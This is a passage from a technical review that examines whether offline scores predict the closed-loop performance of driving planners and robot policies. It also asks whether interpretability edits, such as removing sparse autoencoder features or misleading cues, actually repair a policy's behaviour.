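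The Driving Score has two versions that handle slow driving differently. The CARLA leaderboard's protocol applies a penalty of 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's protocol counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure instead and relaxes the time limit, which gives higher scores. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the leaderboard's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

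### Ranking eight planners

Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners and found eight with both a PDMS and a Driving Score under Bench2Drive's protocol. The table gives these scores and the two PDMS components that matter most here.

| Planner | PDMS | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
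| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

PDMS has a rank correlation of 0.90 with Driving Score. Among its components, progress reaches 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45.

Displacement error is a much worse predictor. Wang and colleagues compare it with Driving Score for seven planners, this time under the leaderboard's protocol, and report ρ = −0.36, but the ranks in their table give about −0.14. (The squared rank differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 6·64/(7·48).) Neither value is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires ρ beyond about ±0.79 with seven planners. The corrected figure slightly strengthens their conclusion, because it means displacement error tells us even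 less about how the planners rank on Driving Score.

The 0.90 correlation is encouraging for simulation-based scores, but eight planners can't support detailed conclusions. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS and from −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance, so the data don't establish that progress is the better predictor. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues also find that NC × DAC × EP, and even DAC + EP, give exactly the same 0.90 as the full formula, and they suggest that time to collision and comfort add little for current planners. That may be true, but eight planners are also too few to distinguish many formulas.

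There is even less evidence that EPDMS predicts Driving Score. Five planners in the collected results have both scores, and the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.40, which could easily be due to chance.

SafeDrive has the best collision avoidance of the eight planners and comes third on PDMS, but fifth on Driving Score. Wang and colleagues argue that it drops because it drives slowly to stay safe and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. This explanation fits badly with their data. They say that the protocol behind these scores handles slow driving separately. SafeDrive also makes more progress offline than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that rank below it on PDMS but above it on Driving Score.

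A simpler possibility is that SafeDrive's safety margins helped it less in traffic that reacts. A car that keeps well away from everyone gets full marks against a recording, but can get stuck when it needs to find a gap in live traffic. Wang and colleagues also mention this effect, but they don't test whether it explains SafeDrive's drop.

### Comparing versions of one planner

The eight planners differ in architecture, sensors and training data, and newer ones tend to be better on every measure. An edited policy differs from its original in only one respect, so it matters more here whether offline scores can rank similar policies.

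Wang and colleagues report that a team at Waymo, the self-driving company, found a power-law relationship between offline loss and closed-loop failures within one family of architectures as training data and computing power grow. Engineers who know the curve can predict a larger model's failure rate from its loss. The relationship breaks down between different architectures. It may also break down for edits, which keep the architecture but change the network in ways unrelated to adding data or computing power.

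Guo and colleagues compared even more similar models. They tested 20 checkpoints of their planner, saved at different points in training, both offline and on Bench2Drive. The offline test played each plan out for three seconds against recorded traffic. Checkpoints with higher combined scores, more progress, or lower displacement error offline drove better on Bench2Drive, but those with better offline scores for collisions and time to collision drove worse.

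Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the vehicles in the offline test don't react. They also found a negative correlation for comfort and attribute it to the many Bench2Drive scenes that call for hard braking. They ran no significance tests, and they sampled the checkpoints after training had stabilised, so the real differences between them may be small. Still, someone claiming a safety gain would want to report the collision measures. An edit that makes a planner keep a greater distance from recorded cars should improve both measures, even if it doesn't reduce collisions in live traffic.

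### Robot arms that never start

Driving has simulators that many teams share, but the final test for a robot arm is usually on a physical robot that someone has to reset by hand after every attempt. An offline substitute would therefore save even more work for robot arms than for driving.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested this on a cheap arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 human demonstrations:

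- ACT, which predicts a sequence of actions directly.
- Diffusion Policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into actions.
- SmolVLA and π0.5, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA builds on a model that takes images and text instructions, and outputs motor commands.

He trained Diffusion Policy on two versions of the data, one without the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved. This gave five groups of models. For each of 82 trained models, he measured the average difference between its actions and the human's in 25 demonstrations kept out of training. He then compared these errors with 930 rollouts on the real arm.

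Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, the groups with lower errors did worse on the robot (ρ = +0.90). Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

The exact correlation is uncertain because it rests on only five groups, and a ranking this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Cowling also points out that he measured errors over 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow further into the future. The comparison between SmolVLA and π0.5 avoids this problem because both use 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost the same, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

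Nearly all of that difference comes from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47% of rollouts with SmolVLA and 96% of rollouts with Diffusion Policy trained on uncut demonstrations, but never with ACT or π0.5. In rollouts where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

A recorded demonstration can't contain this failure, because the human always moves in the end. The uncut recordings also begin with frames in which the human is holding still, so a policy that never moves gets those frames right. When Cowling cut these frames from the training data, matched Diffusion Policy models went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Their offline errors looked slightly worse, but he measured the two sets of errors on different frames, so they aren't directly comparable. Lighting also contributed, because the lab was dimmer during the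 tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy models trained on the uncut recordings started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50.

Across SmolVLA models, offline error had almost no relation to how often the arm started (ρ = −0.18), but it predicted success well among rollouts in which the arm started (ρ = −0.81).

However, some of this predictive power comes from the amount of training data. More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two are correlated within each group. Cowling tested whether error predicts success beyond this by comparing models trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. The correlation with overall success disappeared. In one set of four SmolVLA models, the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts, while the models' errors differed by about 1%. Ten rollouts per model are too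 few to rank most seeds reliably, but a difference between 2 starts and 10 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of offline measure matters too. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise from recorded actions, and their training loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose to two to five times its initial value during training, but the error of their fully denoised actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping training when the held-out loss was lowest would have meant stopping at the first saved checkpoint.

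### Better imitation, fewer completed tasks

*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger simulated study, found a correlation of −0.98 between action error on held-out demonstrations and success rate. The study covered 50 versions of a robot policy trained on 23 kitchen tasks, using five model sizes, five amounts of data and two random seeds.

These policies were trained on 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task, and their success rates ranged from about 14% to 61%. It is easier for offline error to distinguish policies that differ this much than policies that are similar. In another experiment in the same paper, Yang and colleagues changed only how much history the policy could use. Going from five past observations to ten lowered the average action error from 0.138 to 0.132, but the average success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. Both changes appeared with both random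 seeds.

The error improved on 20 of the 23 tasks, while success fell on 15, rose on seven and stayed the same on one. The fall in success could be noise, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time. But the consistent improvement in imitation didn't produce the improvement in success that the overall correlation would suggest. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A longer history helps a policy predict the expert's next action, but it also gives the policy more information that distinguishes its own history from an expert's.

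A small error can also make a whole episode fail, depending on how the task defines success. In a separate block-sorting task, the robot must arrange three blocks and then press a button down at least 5 millimetres. One policy placed the blocks correctly in 99 of 100 episodes but succeeded in only 13, because it usually didn't press the button far enough. After training with a modified loss, the policy placed the blocks correctly in 98 episodes and succeeded in 95. An error averaged over every action in the episode would barely reflect those few millimetres.

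### A compressed policy that passed its offline checks

None of these studies changed the internals of a finished policy, but *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) comes closer. Jia removed four of the 12 transformer layers in Octo, an open-source robot policy, then trained the remaining eight to reproduce the original's internal activations and to predict recorded actions. The smaller "student" kept 86% of the original "teacher's" parameters and ran 1.08 times as fast. Like a test of an interpretability fix, the study examines whether a policy still works after an internal change that looks harmless offline, although Jia wasn't trying to fix anything and didn't use interpretation to choose the layers.

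The student nearly matched the teacher offline. On 600 held-out recordings, its accuracy in predicting when to open and close the gripper was 99.6% of the teacher's, and its error in the direction of movement was 100.0% of the teacher's. It also performed about as well as the teacher on three other datasets that neither policy had trained on.

Jia then ran both policies on a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 rollouts and the student in none. The simulator recorded how far each rollout got, and the table shows this for 24 of them.

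| Stage reached | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Held it for at least five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Carried it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

The student was slightly worse at the early stages and could not do the last one. It held on to the object every time it grasped it, so the problem was carrying the object to the basket.

Jia found a clue by comparing the two policies' commands from four starting positions. The student commanded less upward movement than the teacher, by 6.7 millimetres per step on average and 10.3 in the last third of the episode. Four episodes are too few to establish a cause, and the two arms were in different situations by then. But it suggested that the student wasn't lifting the object high enough, and Jia tested this along with other possible remedies:

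- He trained the student for longer on the same data. It succeeded in 0 of 24 rollouts after 5,000 more steps, and a separate run of 10,000 steps gave 0 of 36.
- He added recordings from Bridge, a dataset from the same kind of task. The student's average gripper and rotation commands moved closer to the teacher's, but it still succeeded in 0 of 24 rollouts.
- He added a fixed upward correction to every command, trying six sizes from 2 to 20 millimetres. No size gave more than one success in 36. The same corrections cut the teacher's successes from 19 to 0 as they grew, so they did affect the arm.
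- He set a lower limit on the vertical command once the gripper started to close. The student still grasped the object in 16 or 17 of 36 rollouts, but succeeded in 0 or 2, depending on the setting.

Because the upward correction failed, the student's fault can't be a steady pull like the one in the earlier lane-keeping example, which a constant correction would have fixed. The student's commands must be wrong in a way that depends on the situation, and the missing lift was only the most visible part. An edit designed around the most obvious symptom in a policy's outputs can therefore leave the rest of the fault in place.

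New training data repaired the student. Jia recorded 324 successful rollouts of the teacher in the simulator and used them for half of each training batch. With everything else unchanged, the student succeeded in 18 of 36 rollouts from starting positions that were not in the recordings, against 17 for the teacher. A control run with the same settings but no teacher rollouts never got more than one success. The student's eight layers therefore gave it enough capacity for the task.

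This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher chose the actions instead of the student, so the new data covered situations the teacher reached and had no examples of recovery from the student's mistakes. Jia suggests that the student had lacked training on the states it reaches in use. The repair fits this explanation only if those states were close enough to the teacher's for the new examples to help.

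The setting may matter as much as who was acting. The offline checks used recordings of real robots, while the rollouts took place in a simulator with different images and physics. Unlike the extra expert laps in Super Tux Kart, the teacher's rollouts gave the student a new kind of data, its first examples from the simulator. They also included only successes and used the teacher's own actions as labels, and Jia's experiment doesn't separate these factors. Scoring the unrepaired student offline on the teacher's simulator recordings would help. If the errors appeared there, the original checks failed mainly because they used the wrong recordings. If not, feedback from the student's own actions would be the more likely cause.

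The case involves one model, one task and one simulator, and Jia claims only that such failures exist. The case still shows that near-perfect offline agreement with the original policy doesn't guarantee that a modified policy works at all.

### Which comparisons can offline scores support?

Offline scores work best for comparing policies of the same design that differ a lot in training data or computing power, as in the WorldToken and Waymo results. The scores are also useful for finding broken training runs and, if they measure the final actions, for judging when a policy has stopped learning from its data. Cowling recommends both uses, but he ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so he couldn't check that success levels off when the error does.

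Offline scores are much less reliable for choosing between different designs. Simulation-based scores such as PDMS help here, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still treat them as a proxy in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They recommend treating displacement error, PDMS and Driving Score as evidence for different claims, and supporting any strong claim with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

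Closely related policies are the hardest to compare offline, and an edited policy is usually very closely related to its original. The two may differ less than policies trained from different random seeds, and the edit may change exactly the behaviour that recordings leave out, such as starting to move or recovering from a bad grasp. An offline test can still support the narrower claim that an edit changes the intended actions in the recorded situations and leaves most others alone. It can also catch obvious damage before anyone puts a robot at risk. Testing whether the edited policy can still do its job requires running it, but this need not take long. In Jia's study, tests on 600 recordings revealed no problem with the student policy, but it never reached the basket in 24 rollouts.

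## Does removing a misleading cue inside a policy repair its behaviour?

In the lane-keeping example, the edit failed because the component that caused the pull also carried the car's position. An edit can also fail when the misleading cue is irrelevant to the right action, even though removing such a cue should do no harm. A policy that could rely on the misleading cue may never have learned the right one, in which case the edit leaves it without a useful cue.

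### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now. The network can therefore reach a low training error by braking when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road, a mistake known as causal confusion.

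An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is to spot. Suppose a ten-minute recording has 6,000 frames, and the driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 5,960 frames, or 99.3%. But when this policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never turns on.

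Only those 40 frames distinguish copying the light from braking for pedestrians. If the light came on in the same frame as the brakes, both explanations would fit the recordings perfectly, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

The previous state and action are a confounder. They influence both what the camera shows now and what the driver does now, so the light and the braking occur together, even though switching on the light by hand would not make the driver brake. A robust policy has to model p(A | do(X)), the probability that the expert takes action A when someone sets the observation X by hand.

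### Asking the expert, or trying it out

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues first train one network to represent every possible explanation. If an observation consists of n separate variables, each may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ candidates. For each training example, they draw a random mask G of n zeros and ones, and the network computes

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Because the network also receives the mask, it can learn what to do when the light is missing. Ablation also sets a variable to zero, but a finished policy has usually had no training without that variable.

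They then choose a mask in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The policies for different masks act, and the researcher picks out the situations in which they disagree most, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. The expert states the right action for each, and the researcher looks for masks whose policies agree with the expert.
- **Rollouts.** The researcher runs the policy for one mask per episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear model that predicts reward from the mask. Masks with a higher predicted reward get more trials.

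The linear model treats each variable's contribution as separate, so it could mislead when two variables matter only in combination. But both methods collect evidence that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues report that expert queries resolved the confusion with orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger needed, because the expert only helps choose between existing candidates.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose which variables to mask by controlling the state in which an episode starts, without querying the expert or using rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert, although it may leave some misleading variables unmasked. They applied it to two small control problems, CartPole and Reacher.

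### Repeating the last action

De Haan and colleagues also showed that the problem arises in ordinary benchmarks. In two control tasks and three Atari games, they gave imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but saw either the normal screen or random noise in place of the previous action. All policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations.

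The policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never reached that reward. In Pong, they had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing a policy by validation loss would have selected the worse one.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When the policies drove, the one with the history covered less distance (145 units against 269), needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The spread between runs was large, particularly for collisions, but the policy without the history did better on all three measures. For the kitchen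 robots in the previous section, a longer history similarly improved imitation but not success.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case the copycat problem. Experts usually repeat their last action, so a policy that can infer that action from recent observations can score well by copying it. The problem is easier because the misleading cue is known in advance, and the paper's method trains entirely on recordings without searching through 2ⁿ explanations. With most interpretability fixes, the researcher first has to work out which internal feature is misleading.

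### Three features in a driving model

All of these remedies act during training. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, instead removed features from GTRS, a driving model that had already been trained. GTRS predicts separate scores for each candidate trajectory on collisions, progress, staying on the road and other criteria, then chooses the best candidate. Just before this scoring step, the model represents each candidate as a list of 256 numbers. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an SAE with 256 features at that point.

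They then estimated how much each feature influences each predicted score. They used gradients for a quick first pass, then replaced the activations of the most promising features with their averages and measured the change. They found a plausible case of causal confusion. Feature 58 responds to a car close ahead but also affects the predicted score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at red lights.

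However, they did not remove feature 58. They removed feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 because both were closely correlated with 177 and also had a strong influence. They don't identify a cue in the scene that any of the three represents, so the experiment tests whether removing apparently harmful features helps, which is a bit different from removing a known misleading cue.

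Setting the three features to zero in every scene had these effects:

| Measure | SAE inserted, no edit | Three features zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.4963 | 0.5926 | +0.0963 |
| PDM score | 0.6047 | 0.6897 | +0.0850 |
| Drivable area | 0.7457 | 0.8754 | +0.1298 (rounded) |
| Driving direction | 0.8943 | 0.9645 | +0.0702 |
| Time to collision | 0.9004 | 0.9667 | +0.0663 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.9179 | 0.9722 | +0.0543 |
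| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Ego progress | 0.6378 | 0.5378 | −0.1000 |

Inserting the SAE lowers the EPDMS, so the original model without an SAE, which scores 0.524, is the fairer baseline. Measured against that baseline, the gain shrinks from 0.096 to 0.069, which is still a large improvement. The share of plans that leave the drivable area falls by about half, from roughly 25% to 12%.

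Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as "improved closed-loop behavior", but their evaluation doesn't support that description. They tested the edit on NAVSIM, which they call an open-loop benchmark in their introduction. The result is grade 3 evidence, from non-reactive simulation, and the edited model never drove. Even the synthetic follow-up images in NAVSIM's second version wouldn't change this, because they are rendered before the test and don't result from the edited model's own driving.

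### Would other edits have done as well?

The study's results suggest that the score is sensitive to small disturbances. Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 SAEs, eight of which explained more than 98% of the variance in the activations. Inserting one of these eight, with no features edited, gave an EPDMS between 0.418 and 0.552. The best scored 0.028 higher than the original model, presumably because its reconstruction errors happened to improve some choices.

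The edited model's 0.593 is well above that range, so reconstruction error alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But zeroing features disturbs the model more than reconstructing them imperfectly, and Motzkus and Bernhard report no control that zeroes three random features of similar strength. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain depends on these particular features.

A more specific control would make the model drive more slowly. The edited model chooses more moderate trajectories, and within a four-second plan, a shorter trajectory has less opportunity to leave the road or hit something. GTRS scores a set of candidate trajectories, so a researcher could subtract a fixed penalty from the scores of the longer ones, large enough to bring average progress down to 0.54. If EPDMS rose by a similar amount, the three features would have no special role in the repair.

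The EPDMS formula favours giving up some progress to avoid leaving the road. Progress has 5/16 of the weight in the weighted-average part of EPDMS, so lowering it from 0.64 to 0.54 reduces an otherwise perfect plan's score from about 0.89 to 0.86. A plan that leaves the road scores 0, and keeping it on the road at the lower progress raises its score to about 0.86. Preventing one such failure therefore offsets the same loss of progress in nearly 30 other scenes.

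Motzkus and Bernhard also don't say which data they used to select the three features, or how many other combinations they tried. If they selected the features on the same NAVSIM evaluation scenes they report results on, some of the gain could be specific to those scenes. This is harder to rule out because NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive and repeated visits to the same places.

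### What the lost progress could mean on the road

A 16% loss of progress may be harmless in one plan, but a car replans many times a minute. At a busy junction, an edited model with a slight bias towards waiting could plan to wait each time, so that the car never enters.

The copycat problem may also be relevant. GTRS receives the car's current speed and acceleration as inputs. In recordings, a slow car usually stays slow for the next few seconds, so a planner may learn to propose short trajectories at low speed. If the edit slows the car, the next speed reading is lower, and the model may choose an even shorter trajectory. NAVSIM takes the first speed reading from a human's drive, so it wouldn't show the start of such a cycle.

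Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observed something similar in another planner. When they fixed its speed input at zero during simulated drives, it planned points very close together, and the car crept forward as if it were always just setting off. The mechanism is realistic, but this result doesn't establish that GTRS would do the same.

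The lost progress could equally be a good sign. If the edit removes only plans that cut corners or enter the wrong lane, the car loses a little time and avoids accidents. Closed-loop feedback would help, because a car that stays in its lane meets fewer awkward situations later.

The correlations in the previous section don't show which of these would happen. Among eight planners, offline progress correlated more strongly with Driving Score than collision avoidance did, but better planners tend to get further for many reasons, such as recognising a gap in traffic sooner. An edit that gives up progress for fewer collisions slows a planner down without making it resemble the weaker planners in those other respects, so the correlation doesn't show that the edit would lower its Driving Score. Running GTRS with and without the edit on the same routes would answer the question directly.

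### An improvement of five centimetres

The driving study by Gagvani and colleagues, whose SAE edits appeared in the first section, has better controls and makes more modest claims. They trained a small additional network, called an adapter, that uses the SAE's features to correct the planner's predicted error for each of its 50 candidate trajectories. The adapter reduced the average displacement error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44%, or about five centimetres from a base error of 1.40 metres.

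An identical adapter that received the original activations instead of SAE features achieved a 2.74% improvement, 80% of that achieved with the SAE features. Another version, which replaced the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised one of the same size and trained it along with the adapter, achieved 2.86%. The SAE itself therefore accounted for about one centimetre of the improvement. Validation loss determined when training stopped, and the reported results also come from the validation data, which could slightly inflate the scores of all three adapters.

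The adapter shows that the features contain information useful for choosing trajectories. It doesn't remove a cue or edit any feature, so it doesn't show that changing a feature repairs the planner.

Their steering experiments are closer to a test of that claim. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. They then amplified those features directly and measured braking. A feature's response to the image and its effect on braking had matching directions in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the response and the braking effect was only 0.17.

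Some features worked much better. For example, amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. But in general, a feature's natural association with behaviour did not reliably predict the effect of changing it. For the curvature of the planned path, the association and the effect had the same direction for only 40% of features. Removing a feature because it was usually active in sharp turns could easily make the turns sharper.

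All of these tests were open-loop, as Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changes that displacement error barely registers

Offline scores can also miss a change that did occur. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for road users and objects that affect a planner's decision although they physically shouldn't. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues of the previous section.) As in the brake-light problem, recordings alone can't separate a cause from something that always accompanies it, so the method uses the geometry of the scene as independent evidence.

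For each detected object i, they remove it from the planner's internal representation and measure how much the plan changes. Dividing by the largest change in that frame gives an influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1. They also calculate its physical relevance:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures overlap with the car's path, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object. In a single frame, the suspicion score is Iᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), so it is high for an object that strongly affects the plan but appears physically irrelevant. The method never flags objects with ρ of 0.6 or more. It masks other objects with a suspicion score above 0.5 and reruns the planner.

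The first test of CADET used 400 synthetic scenes and a hand-written planner that braked for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. Of the objects that CADET flagged, 95% were ones the planner wrongly relied on, and it found 89% of all such objects. Flagging objects by influence alone had a precision of only 34%, because real hazards also strongly influence the planner. In the scene with the largest change, masking three roadside objects increased the planned distance from 23.0 to 35.9 metres.

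This planner was an easy case for repair because Guo, Chen and colleagues had added the bad braking rules to a set of good ones, and the good rules were still there after they removed the mailboxes. A network that had learned to use mailboxes instead of hazards would have had no good rules left.

They then applied the method to SparseDrive, a real planner, on 81 recorded frames. Physically relevant road users had an average influence 9.5 times that of irrelevant ones. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame had about the same effect as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046). They treat this as evidence of occasional serious confusion, but comparing the largest of dozens of values with an average exaggerates the problem.

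Masking the flagged objects removed their influence and left the average influence of relevant road users almost the same, at 0.041. Displacement error rose by 8%, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe the displacement error as unchanged, and the increase is small next to the differences between planners. Displacement error alone would hardly show that the planner had stopped responding to a whole set of objects.

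The evidence doesn't show that the edit improved the planner. Both standard measures got slightly worse, and the evidence in the edit's favour is a stability score that rose from 0.887 to 0.896. This score measures how little the plan changes when all the objects with low ρ are deleted. A mask that has already deleted those objects automatically gets a perfect score, whether or not the planner relied on them. Guo, Chen and colleagues found this flaw and designed better tests for their synthetic scenes, where they know the true status of every object. Real recordings have no such labels, so for SparseDrive they could only report the flawed score as an upper bound.

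The formula for ρ also raises a safety concern. A child standing still at the kerb does not overlap the car's path and has no predicted time to collision, so π and τ are both zero. ρ is then zero too, however large the weight for pedestrians. If the planner sensibly slows down for the child, the method would flag the child as a misleading influence and mask them. Masking the child might barely change displacement error, because in recordings the child usually stays on the pavement. The team leaves closed-loop testing to future work.

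### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Researchers removed a misleading cue in the Atari game Pong and then let the agent play. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can estimate where the ball is from the height of the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary deep networks had learned to use this shortcut. These agents scored well, and maps of the important image regions suggested sensible reasons for their actions. But when the opponent was made invisible, the agents couldn't even catch the ball.

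Closed-loop testing in the normal game couldn't expose this failure because the opponent followed the ball in every rollout, just as it had in training. A full rollout reveals reliance on a misleading cue only if the agent reaches situations in which the cue no longer tracks the true cause. In driving, the policy's own actions can create such situations, as with the brake light, but in Pong the researchers had to change the game to create them.

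To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues built agents that make decisions in readable stages. One stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, the next calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and a small network or decision tree uses these to choose an action. A person can delete any of the relations, and for Pong they deleted the one between the agent's paddle and the opponent's.

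They tested the agents in the normal game and in two altered versions, one with an invisible opponent and one where the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. They report that deleting the misleading relation corrected the problem, with scores averaged over three training runs. But they deleted it before training, so the agent had to learn to follow the ball from the start. The experiment supports removing a misleading cue and retraining. They did not test whether deleting the same relation from a trained agent would work, and an agent that had only ever followed the opponent's paddle would probably have stopped playing sensibly.

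### Switching off a driving planner's inputs

Li and colleagues come closer to editing a finished policy. They trained a planner called DriveInsight for the CARLA simulator, then had it drive with each input to its final planning stage set to zero in turn. The unedited planner had a Driving Score of 95.3 on short 70-metre routes.

Removing the traffic-light information cut the planner's score to 49.7, removing the detailed route cut it to 20.6, and removing the current speed cut it to 88.6. Without past speeds, the obvious source of a copycat problem, it scored 93.9. The planner therefore didn't depend much on past speeds, but removing them didn't improve its driving either.

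Zeroing the list of obstacles also made little difference, with a score of 94.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the list is unimportant to the final plan. However, the planner can still detect obstacles without the list, because it also receives a bird's-eye-view representation, built from cameras and laser scans, that shows the same obstacles. Removing that representation cut the score to 51.7. Removing one copy of a cue can thus leave the behaviour intact, even in full rollouts.

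Only removing the high-level command (such as "turn left") raised the score, by 1.3 points to 96.6, and a change that small on 32 short routes could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also trained the planner with some inputs randomly missing, much as de Haan and colleagues trained with random masks, so it was better prepared for these tests than most finished policies would be. Even so, Li and colleagues found some inputs that the planner needed and others that it could do without, but no harmful input whose removal repaired its driving.

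### CausalVAD in closed loop

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best closed-loop evidence for removing misleading influences from a driving network in *CausalVAD*. They started with VAD-tiny, a planner that represents road users and map elements as separate vectors. They ran a trained version over the whole training set, grouped its vectors into clusters, and used the cluster centres to stand for typical driving contexts. They then added modules that estimate the part of each vector that is predictable from these contexts and subtract some of that part. This is meant to stop the planner from, for example, slowing down at every junction because other cars often brake there.

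Tang and colleagues trained the network from scratch with these modules in place, so CausalVAD, like the Pong agents, is a retrained policy. Its collision rate on nuScenes recordings was 75% lower than VAD-tiny's (0.11% against 0.44%), and its displacement error was 27% lower. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, its Driving Score was 49.8 against 42.7, and its success rate was 19.4% against 14.2%.

The improvement therefore carried over to closed loop, but the gain there looks much smaller than a 75% cut in collisions. The planner still failed on four out of five routes. On 220 routes, the higher success rate amounts to about 12 more successes, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the routes were independent. The new modules also add 4.7 million parameters, which may account for some of the improvement.

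Tang and colleagues also tested whether CausalVAD had stopped relying on the car's own speed as a shortcut, by giving both planners false speed readings. On recordings, the evidence looks good. With a speed reading of zero, displacement error rose by 6.2 metres for VAD-tiny and by 4.3 metres for CausalVAD. They ran the same test in closed loop:

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny, Driving Score | CausalVAD, Driving Score |
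|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the true speed | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 21.0 | 28.1 |
| Zero | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| 100 metres per second | 2.9 | 6.5 |

CausalVAD scores higher than VAD-tiny in every row, but it also starts from a higher score. When the speed reading is set to zero, CausalVAD loses 31.8 points and VAD-tiny loses 30.6. When the reading is halved, they lose 4.7 and 3.5 points. CausalVAD keeps a larger share of its original score when the reading is zero (36% against 28%), so the comparison depends partly on how the loss is measured. On recordings, CausalVAD clearly depended less on speed, but this difference is much harder to find when the planners drive. CausalVAD seems to drive somewhat better than VAD-tiny, but the closed-loop results don't establish whether removing the speed shortcut is the reason.

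## Do sparse autoencoders that pass offline checks keep a robot working?

Inserting an SAE into the driving model GTRS changed its score even when no features were edited. The same can happen in robots, where researchers have measured the effect in full rollouts. At every step, they replace the activations h at one layer of the policy with the SAE's reconstruction D(E(h)) and change nothing else. If the robot's success rate falls, the reconstruction has lost something the policy needs, even if it scores well offline.

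### Averaging away the phase of a movement

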